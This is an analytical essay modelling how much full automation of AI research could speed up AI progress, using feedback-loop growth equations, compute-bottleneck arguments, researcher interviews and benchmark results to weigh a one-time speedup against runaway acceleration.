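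Suppose human research labour and compute both grow at a rate *h* before automation. Research input then also grows at *h*, and software efficiency grows at *r* × *h*.

After automation, research labour grows for several reasons. More chips can run more copies of the automated researcher. More training compute also makes each copy more productive. Suppose that each of these effects produces one doubling of labour for every doubling of compute, so that together they make labour grow at 2*h*. Better software then adds to labour as well. If software efficiency grows at a rate *s*, labour grows at 2*h* + *s*, and therefore:

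*s* = *r* × [α(2*h* + *s*) + (1 − α)*h*]

The unknown rate *s* appears on both sides because software progress speeds itself up. Solving for it gives:

*s* = *rh* × (1 + α) × 1/(1 − α*r*)

Software efficiency used to grow at *rh*, so the speedup multiplier for software is (1 + α)/(1 − α*r*). With α = 0.5, growing compute raises the pace by a factor of 1.5, because it now adds to labour twice as fast as hiring used to. The feedback loop multiplies the pace by a further 1/(1 − α*r*).

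| α*r* | Feedback factor, 1/(1 − α*r*) | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 8 |

The last column again assumes that software and compute used to contribute equally.

The feedback factor is the sum of a series. An extra 1% of growth in software efficiency adds 1% to the growth of research labour. That extra labour adds α*r*% to software growth, which adds (α*r*)²% in the next round, and so on. With α*r* = 2/3, the total is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3. Each round adds less than the last, so the pace settles at a finite multiple of its old value.

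The labour share appears in the factor because better software gives a company more researchers but no more chips. Extra experiment compute improves the software, and the better software supplies more labour but no more experiment compute.

Davidson uses the same feedback factor in his calculator but writes it as *r*cog instead of α*r*. His quick guesses gave a 3.3-fold speedup in software and a 2.1-fold speedup overall. The calculator lets users choose how fast the human workforce was growing and how much training compute improves an automated researcher. For example, in the case with α*r* = 2/3, the software speedup would be 6 instead of 4.5 if human labour had been growing only half as fast as compute.

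The row with α*r* = 2/3 uses *r* = 4/3, the same value that led to runaway growth when compute stayed constant. The outcomes differ because labour is the only input to research in the runaway example, while experiments have half the weight here. Forethought includes α in its definition of *r*, so its *r* corresponds to α*r* here. An *r* of 1.2 means accelerating progress in Forethought's paper, but here, with a labour share of 0.5, it gives α*r* = 0.6 and a lasting one-time speedup.

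A permanent rise in the growth rate is a familiar possibility in economics. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list it as a possible effect of AI on economic output and compare it to the Industrial Revolution. In AI research, though, the speedup lasts only as long as its sources do. If the growth rate of compute halves, the new pace of software progress eventually halves too.

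The calculation also relies on the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a given percentage increase in labour always raises output by the same percentage, however few experiments there are. That assumption favours automation. If a shortage of experiments eventually makes extra labour useless, software growth will depend only on growth in compute. With the numbers above, it would fall back to *r* × *h*, the rate before automation.

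### How the pace reaches its new level

The formula gives the pace at which progress eventually settles, but the pace just after automation could be very different. It starts at the baseline and climbs if AI systems at first do only as much research as the people they replace, and it starts high and falls if they immediately do far more.

The table shows both possibilities for α*r* = 2/3, with λ = 0.5, β = 0.375 and α = 0.5. All figures are multiples of the baseline rate of software progress.

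| Years after full automation | AI at first only replaces human labour | AI immediately raises the pace eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Long run | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The middle and right-hand columns both settle at 4.5 times the baseline. Someone who saw only the first five years of the middle column could easily conclude that the acceleration was sustained, while the right-hand column looks more like a speedup that is wearing off.

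Starting pace matters a great deal for a near target. Over the first three years, the process that starts at eight times the baseline produces about ten years of total AI progress, and the one that starts at the baseline produces about four. Both have the same long-run multiplier, so it alone is a poor guide to when transformative AI would arrive.

Ord gives a more general reason for caution about short series of measurements. If the relationship between *A* and its growth could take any form, whether growth explodes depends on that relationship over its entire range. Weak returns could improve later, and strong returns could disappear. A measured value above the threshold is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. The evidence is even weaker near the threshold, where small errors in rough data can reverse the prediction.

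### When the loop is strong enough

If α*r* is greater than 1, each round of the feedback loop adds more than the last, so the series has no finite sum and the pace keeps rising. Growing compute makes the pace rise faster, but the acceleration would continue without new chips.

A one-time speedup just below the threshold could produce faster progress for years than sustained acceleration just above it. For example, a process with α*r* = 0.9 settles at 15 times the old pace of software progress, while one with α*r* = 1.01 accelerates forever in the model but might take a long time to reach that pace.

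Acceleration can also end as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm could achieve. Forethought models this by subtracting a fixed amount from its *r* each time software efficiency doubles, until *r* reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, progress would stop accelerating after about a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress would still be fast at that point, but each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

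However, a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might be part of a larger loop. The calculation of the lasting speedup assumes that AI research doesn't affect compute growth. But AI could help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two such channels. Advances in one area of research speed up other areas, and higher economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two channels together overcome diminishing returns.

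One simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, reaches a mathematical singularity within six years with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. A one-time speedup in software could therefore be an early stage of a broader acceleration. The larger loop would probably take longer to start because it depends on new chips.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same economists, models the whole economy and finds that AI has to automate 8% of tasks to double the steady growth rate of output, and 13% to make growth explosive. The next 5% of tasks therefore has a much larger effect than the first 8%, much as the feedback factor rises steeply when α*r* approaches 1. The effect also depends on which tasks AI automates. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production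 of final goods.

The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and the economists acknowledge that it depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is a Cobb-Douglas function for combining tasks, which makes bottlenecks much milder than in the strictest version of Benjamin Jones's model. The economists find that bottlenecks do not change the overall conclusion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This could be hard in work that requires factories or laboratories.

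### Limits on parallel research

Strong feedback can also produce only a one-time speedup if there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up the work. Jones's equation has no such limit. Each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the pace by the same factor, however many there already are. With λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would work a million times as fast. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the team, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test the results, probably several times over.

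AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time. A million automated researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

Trammell therefore adds an input, which he calls parallelization technology, to the growth model. It covers whatever helps researchers divide their work and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress at any time depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the ability to coordinate it.

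If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may cause a lasting one-time speedup without making growth accelerate indefinitely, even if *r* is high enough for an explosion in the standard model.

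Automation might also make research much easier to coordinate. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, though the number would still be finite. He also expects AI to speed up research in ways that do not depend on the number of researchers. Individual systems could become smarter, and they would not leave to found competing companies. With further work, a team of AI systems could think in more varied ways than a human team, although copies of the same system currently tend to share the same biases.

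Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, the historical record is little help in predicting the effect of a sudden, enormous increase in research labour. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Until someone does this, a high estimate of *r* is weaker evidence for sustained acceleration than it appears.

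### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

In the model with constant compute, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date whenever *r* is above 1, so its graph has a vertical asymptote at that date.

Ord's main example of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*)

The growth rate here is log(*A*), which rises without limit as *A* grows, but slowly enough that *A* is finite at every date. If time is in years and *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. If the growth rate were log(*A*) raised to any power greater than 1, *A* would reach infinity at a finite date.

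The test is how long *A* takes to reach infinity. The time each small gain takes is inversely proportional to the current speed of growth. These times add up to a finite total if growth speeds up fast enough, and to an infinite total otherwise. If *A* grows at a speed proportional to *A* × log(*A*), the total is infinite.

Ord suggests that research might follow this equation if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the group grew, because researchers learn from each other's work. He admits that the range of such equations is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push research outside it. Still, the example shows that a rising growth rate does not prove that an asymptote lies ahead. If *A* grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but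 never become infinite.

The choice of measure can also create an asymptote that means very little. Suppose researchers measure an AI system by how long it works on a certain kind of task before making a mistake. As its reliability approaches 100%, this time approaches infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete, has a similar property. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly.

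When transformative AI arrives depends mainly on how quickly the growth rate rises before AI reaches the transformative level. Whether there is an asymptote hardly matters, because that level is a finite distance away.

### The time around the loop

Equations like Jones's treat feedback as continuous, as though each improvement immediately helped with the next. Real feedback comes in steps, because an AI system has to find an improvement and a company has to put it into use before the improvement can speed up further research. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If the generation time stays constant or has a minimum, there can be no asymptote, however much AI improves in each step. For example, an AI system whose score was squared every year would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, but its score would still be finite after any number of years.

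The loop could reach infinity by a fixed date only if it ran infinitely many times before then, so the generation time would have to approach zero fast enough for all the generations to fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model is a simple example. Suppose that AI does the research needed to double computing speeds, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years.

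Shrinking generation times do not always produce an asymptote. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the times still add up to infinity. If they instead shrink to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, the total is finite. Ord proves that growth in steps has an asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* eventually passes every finite level. The improvements do not need to get bigger, since adding 1 to *A* each generation would be enough if the loop sped up quickly enough.

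Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work, but such changes improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out. Better methods for training a model from scratch take months to develop and use, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten many of these times considerably, but each would probably reach a minimum above zero.

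A minimum generation time can turn acceleration into a one-time speedup. Suppose that each trip around the loop improves AI by the same proportion and takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of three months. If the first trip takes 12 months, progress runs at its original pace for a year, at twice that pace for the next six months, and at four times the original pace from then on. Without the minimum, trip times would keep halving, and the modeled level of AI capability would reach infinity after two years.

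Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could well follow this pattern. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth, and automation then shortens the loop until growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually AI approaches some limit on its abilities and progress slows. Overall, a temporary acceleration is followed by a lasting speedup, which might be very large. Ord points out that if automation made AI research run ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

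## How large the speedup from full automation could be

Ord's tenfold speedup is only an illustration, and a company that automated all its researchers' work might get much less. It would certainly have far more labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading developer's present computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. *m* depends on how much faster research goes when labour grows a thousandfold but the supply of chips for experiments does not suddenly increase.

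### The case for a large speedup

Greenblatt's LessWrong post of May 2026 gives two main reasons to expect a large speedup even if no self-sustaining loop follows. Research labour would increase suddenly, and extra chips would become more useful because they would also add to research labour.

He thinks growth in labour has contributed little to recent progress. Compute for research and training has grown about fourfold a year, while the number of employees has tripled. But new employees need training, and each round of hiring has fewer talented people to choose from, so he thinks tripling the staff helps about as much as doubling it with equally good people who need no training. After allowing for duplicated work and coordination, he estimates that a year of hiring helps about as much as making the existing staff 1.3 times faster.

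A sceptic could use the same figures to argue that progress depends mainly on chips, so adding a lot of labour would achieve little. Greenblatt answers that tripling the number of employees helps less than tripling how fast they think, because extra employees get in each other's way. Automation increases both the number of workers and their speed, whereas recent hiring has increased only the number.

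Some of the speedup could also come from the leading company buying more compute from its rivals. Once automation makes labour cheap and similar everywhere, a company that has fallen behind might do better by selling its chips to the leader than by using them, and its investors might press it to sell.

The speedup is smaller than it first appears for two reasons. Partly automated research will already have used up some of the easy gains before full automation arrives. Growth in compute may also have slowed by then, so *m* would multiply a lower baseline rate.

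### A near miss in the AI Futures Model

Greenblatt supports his case with a simulation from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which models software research at a leading AI company. In the model, coding ability determines how quickly the company can run experiments, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. Effort improves software according to Jones's growth equation, so later improvements take more work. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI systems' taste.

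A simulation passes through three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of the company's coding.
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which completes the automation of AI research.
3. AI systems improve their own successors without human help.

In the third stage, better coding matters less and less because a shortage of chips holds up experiments. Progress then depends mainly on taste. If each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement, progress keeps accelerating, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. In other simulations, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

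Greenblatt chose a simulation that falls just short of a software-driven explosion. AI still makes a little over two years' worth of progress in the year after full automation. It takes slightly less than a year to go from matching the best AI researchers to surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the same simulation, AI speeds up software research 24-fold at the moment of full automation and 270-fold a year later. These figures are so much larger than the two years of progress probably because they are relative to what human researchers could achieve without AI at that moment. By then software would be so advanced that humans working alone would make very slow progress. A year of progress refers to the much faster pace of an ordinary recent year, so the relevant *m* in this simulation is a little over 2.

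Greenblatt suspects the true figure would be somewhat higher. Outside coding, the model effectively leaves out how many AI systems a company has and how fast they think. It also doesn't let the company switch to research that needs many ideas and few chips. Lifland, one of the model's developers, makes a similar adjustment. He raises the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the modeled company can't switch research methods and partly because the model leaves out automation of chip research and the wider economy.

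However, a single simulation cannot show how likely such a speedup is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and offers an alternative with eight. Most runs of the simpler model produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, without complete automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Large gains therefore do not depend on the larger model's details, though both models assume that AI will take over a rapidly growing share of research.

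### Slow corporations

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, start from the opposite case and ask how much progress would slow if researchers were slower, fewer and less talented. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

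| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to researchers | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

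AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, so they experience the year as 50 years. To them, the company's 10 million chips seem to run 50 times more slowly, which is equivalent to having 200,000 chips at ordinary speed.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, which would make its progress at least ten times as fast. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases speed by a similar factor and the number of researchers by a larger one, so he expects progress to speed up by at least another factor of ten, and his best guess is 20.

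Many people feel that SlowCorp would be crippled and also that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly better than NormalCorp. To hold both views consistently, they need a reason why extra labour stops being useful at almost exactly the amount that companies happen to have today. Chan and colleagues argue more simply that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower.

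Greenblatt and Lifland make several assumptions on AutomatedCorp's behalf:

- Each AI researcher needs only about ten H100s to think at 50 times human speed. All 200,000 would then use a fifth of the company's chips. This probably describes a company some time after it first achieves full automation, once running costs have fallen.
- The copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas.
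- AutomatedCorp cannot spend five of its 50 years on a single training run unless it could also complete that run in a tenth of a calendar year on far more chips.

The comparison also allows for the difficulty of dividing up research. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, while NormalCorp has only five times as many as SlowCorp. If five times as many researchers work 5^0.7 = 3.1 times as fast, then 50 times as many would give about the same speedup even with a much harsher penalty for adding people, since 50^0.3 = 3.2.

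One reason to doubt the symmetry is that companies already choose how much to spend on staff and on chips. Wheat needs both land and water, so a farm that lost 99% of its water would lose most of its crop, but one with 100 times as much water would gain little. If NormalCorp has the right balance of staff and chips, less labour could hurt a great deal while more labour could help only slightly.

Greenblatt doubts that today's balance is special. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-millionfold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and 2025, and it remained useful throughout. Companies also have little control over how fast their staff think, because they can't hire someone who thinks 50 times as fast at any salary. He imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better at research than the median AI employee. To aliens considering the same question,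 NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Unless we know how close human research is to some absolute limit, we have no more reason than the aliens to think we have reached it.

A harder problem is that research methods adapt to the resources available. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many well. If researchers had always been scarce and slow, the field would have automated its searches long ago and designed training runs that finish in a day, and SlowCorp would do much better than if it were created overnight. SlowCorp therefore seems likely to fail partly because we imagine a sudden shock, which is weak evidence about the value of labour. AutomatedCorp would face a shock too, but its researchers would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt.

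### What does not speed up

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster. Its formula matches the one in Benjamin Jones's strict model of research bottlenecks, except that speed gains replace cost savings.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and automation makes 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did the automated work instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

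Amdahl's law is a good objection to large speedups from partial automation, where a few tasks that still need people can hold research back, but this objection doesn't apply to full automation. As *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out, an AI system reaches the *AI 2027* milestones only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. If a company still needs people for one slow task, it has not automated all of its research. Tasks that are hard to automate can therefore delay the speedup from full automation by years, but they don't make it smaller.

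After full automation, the remaining time is mostly spent waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. AI researchers can shorten this wait by learning the same things from fewer experiments. Halving the number of experiments would cut the remaining 20 days to ten and bring the project's total speedup to 9.3 times. At that stage, choosing experiments better saves far more time than coding even faster.

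### Experiments near the frontier

Researchers may be unable to save much compute if the most useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. This also weakens Greenblatt's reply about the ten-millionfold rise in compute. As companies acquired more chips, they trained larger models, so they may be able to run only roughly as many near-frontier experiments today as they could a decade ago. In that case, labour and useful experiments have stayed roughly in balance, and there is no historical example of labour outgrowing useful experiments by a factor of a thousand.

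Some discoveries probably required large models. Training on human ratings, the method that made chatbots helpful, may do nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers who ran thousands of experiments on such models might have concluded that the method was useless. Many other techniques help small models but fail or do harm in large ones, so companies test new ideas at several sizes before using them in a major training run.

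The automated company could respond by planning to train its next model with a thousandth of the compute and running many experiments near that scale. By one rough estimate, this would set it back a little over four years of software progress. If research at the smaller scale went ten times as fast, the company would catch up in about five months. This works only if the smaller models are still capable enough for the discoveries that matter.

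Past experience also counts against the most extreme form of the objection. Companies still use the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although its inventors tested it on far smaller systems. So at least some small-scale discoveries keep working after enormous increases in compute. However, each new improvement may take more resources to find than the last.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the dispute in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace research compute. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually makes extra labour worthless.

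Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weight and labour grows by a factor of *L* while compute stays the same, research speeds up by:

(0.5 × *L*^(−0.4) + 0.5)^(−2.5)

As *L* becomes infinite, this approaches 5.7, which Forethought rounds to 6.

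| Increase in research labour | Software speedup, elasticity 1 | Software speedup, elasticity about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 3.9 |
| 900-fold | 30 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 |

These figures leave out duplicated work, which would reduce every speedup except the limit. A modest change in elasticity makes little difference when labour grows tenfold but a very large difference when it grows 900-fold. AI companies have plenty of experience with tenfold increases but none with 900-fold ones, so their past results can't settle which column is closer to the truth. An estimate from manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research, but it shows that an ordinary degree of complementarity would be enough to rule out a 20-fold software speedup.

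### Five researchers' estimates

The 900-fold row matches a scenario that Forethought put to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024, as described in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company. Each copy had the same skills as the person it replaced but thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional chips.

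Each researcher first considered a real past project, then estimated how quickly the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The last column converts those answers into values of *m* for total AI progress.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Time for ordinary progress | Implied overall *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
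| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarises the range as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, although the first researcher's answer for three years of progress implies only 1.5 times. The median is 3.3 times if only each researcher's estimate for their shortest period is counted. The researchers disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or fade. The first and fifth expected a higher average pace over longer periods, while the fourth expected the speedup to fall from tenfold to about threefold over ten years of progress.

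Most of them said the main limit was the time experiments take. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not produce an enormous speedup. Another could think of many promising changes to training methods and model design but pointed out that testing each one would still require chips. Their estimates of *m* therefore depended heavily on how much more they thought AI could learn from the same compute. Forethought asked about four ways to do this.

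| Researcher | No bugs in experiments | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.5–2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster | Very little |
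| 5 | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% |

The estimates in the first three columns cover the experimental part of a project, while the numerical estimates in the last column cover the whole project. The second researcher also expected a doubling from each of four technical changes: lower-precision arithmetic in training, and improvements to model architecture, data selection and optimisers.

Part of the disagreement over bugs was about what counts as one. A coding error in a large experiment rarely wastes much time, because researchers normally catch it in a smaller run. But if "bug" also covers running an experiment that answers the wrong question, avoiding bugs could save a lot of time. On experiment design, one researcher thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in their results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI could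 gain a lot by finding more of them.

The researchers also mentioned work that AI could do with little compute, such as writing better instructions and supporting programs for existing models, creating many specialised versions of them, or producing high-quality text for training the next one. A company might concentrate on this work when it suddenly had far more labour than chips.

The sample was only five people, whom Forethought found through its own professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interview scenario also gave each copy exactly the skills of the employee it replaced, whereas real AI researchers would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In AutomatedCorp, every AI researcher is world-class, and that difference alone could explain why Greenblatt's best guess is higher than most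 of the interview estimates.

### Whether research judgement can grow with labour

Adding 900 times as much labour may not lead to better experiments if the copies have the same skills, and therefore the same judgement, as today's staff. Researchers may acquire judgement almost entirely by seeing how similar experiments turned out. If so, judgement grows with the number of experiments, which depends on chips. The copies could think longer about each design, but that may soon stop helping.

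Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also argues that AI researchers look through data, develop intuitions and take expensive gambles on them. While developing the language model Tülu 3, for example, researchers found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, which the article calls a lucky find. AI systems that make rapid small changes to raise a single score could greatly improve an existing method and still miss the ideas that lead to a new one.

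In a long reply printed beneath the essay, one respondent argues that full automation includes judgement by definition. *AI 2027* estimates that AI that can only code would speed up research about fivefold, and that AI that also matches the best researchers at messy data work and finding new approaches would speed it up 25-fold. The respondent would lower the first estimate to threefold. The reply is a good answer to the objection that AI will lack judgement, since that would mostly delay full automation, but it doesn't explain how AI could get more out of each experiment than the people it replaced.

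AI could develop better research judgement than human researchers if it learned from more of a company's experience. Human researchers know their own experiments well but hear only summaries of most others. An AI system could train on complete records of every experiment, including the failures, which might more than make up for learning less than a person from each one. Companies could also train AI to predict the results of past experiments, or reward it when its ideas improved small models.

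The first direct test suggests that AI can already use scarce compute better than human experts, at least on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human result was the baseline.

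Claude Opus 5.5 performed best, matching the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of their average cost. The leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

However, the tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and 40 hours on one chip is tiny compared with the experiments companies use to prepare a new model. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems, so the test didn't measure whether AI can recognise a problem worth solving. The test also didn't require discoveries to work at a much larger scale, where human researchers most need good judgement.

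The models' final scores, measured against the experts' scores, doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is quickly getting better at reaching an expert's answer with less compute, but it is improving much more slowly at finding a better answer. A large *m* requires progress beyond what humans have found, so the slower trend may be more relevant.

If the faster trend continued and applied to research at leading companies, full automation without a self-sustaining loop might never occur. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution, and it relies heavily on the assumption that eight small tasks represent frontier research well.

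### From software progress to total progress

Most of these estimates cover only software progress. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software and half to compute, so making software progress four times as fast would make total progress 2.5 times as fast.

| Estimate | Software speedup | Overall *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 2.5 |
| Forethought's limit at an elasticity of about 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 |
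| AutomatedCorp, minimum | 10 | 5.5 |
| AutomatedCorp, best guess | 20 | 10.5 |

The interview estimates need no conversion because Forethought asked about total progress. They imply even larger software speedups. If compute grows as before, software progress would have to be 39 times as fast to make total progress 20 times as fast.

The equal split is uncertain, and it matters more for large speedups. If software supplied two thirds of progress, a 20-fold software speedup would raise the total 13.7-fold. Greenblatt expects growth in compute to slow by around 2030, so software's share could well rise. But slower growth in compute would also lower the baseline rate of progress, so the same research would count as more years of progress at the 2031 rate than at the 2024 rate.

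Forecasters who consider total progress directly have been much more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which corresponds to an *m* of 3. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month. By contrast, Forethought considers an initial speedup of more than threefold likely once AI research is fully automated. The two views are compatible if full automation is unlikely to come soon, but even the 18% estimate suggests that many forecasters doubt AI labour would have so large an effect.

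The conversion also assumes that software keeps its higher pace for the whole year. Greenblatt thinks a company like AutomatedCorp that began with a software speedup above 20-fold would probably still make at least three years of total progress in the first year, even if further improvements quickly became harder to find. That minimum is less than a third of the 10.5 years in the table.

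## How long a one-time speedup lasts

Greenblatt's lower figure of three years of progress in one year would be enough to reach a near target, even if the pace then fell sharply. A more distant target requires the higher pace to continue, as does the third premise of the argument for a single speedup. How long it continues depends heavily on chips, because a weak feedback loop holds a steady pace only while companies keep adding chips.

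### Slower growth in compute

In the model of a lasting speedup, software progress settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and software improves three times as fast as before. If compute then grows at half its old rate, software progress eventually runs at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times its old pace. Software and compute growth normally each supply half of AI progress, so total progress runs at 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 times its old rate, the same as when people did the research.

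Davidson's calculator assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate after automation. If that rate halved, his software speedup would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.65-fold, and his overall speedup from about 2.1-fold to about 1.1-fold.

Automation would still help a great deal in this case, because without it progress would run at half the old rate. If the company had three years of progress left at the old rate, it would need three calendar years with automation and six without it. The slowdown in compute would postpone transformative AI, but the speedup would save three years, twice as much as if compute had kept growing.

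The pace would also drop gradually. When compute growth halves, a company keeps all the chips it has but adds new ones too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In the earlier example, software progress settles at 4.5 times its old pace. If compute growth then halved, the pace would be 3.6 times the old one after a year and 2.9 times after three years, and would eventually settle at 2.25 times.

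*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate the effect of a slowdown. It forecasts METR's time horizon using Jones's growth equation, but with experiment compute as the only input to software research. Software then improves at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons.

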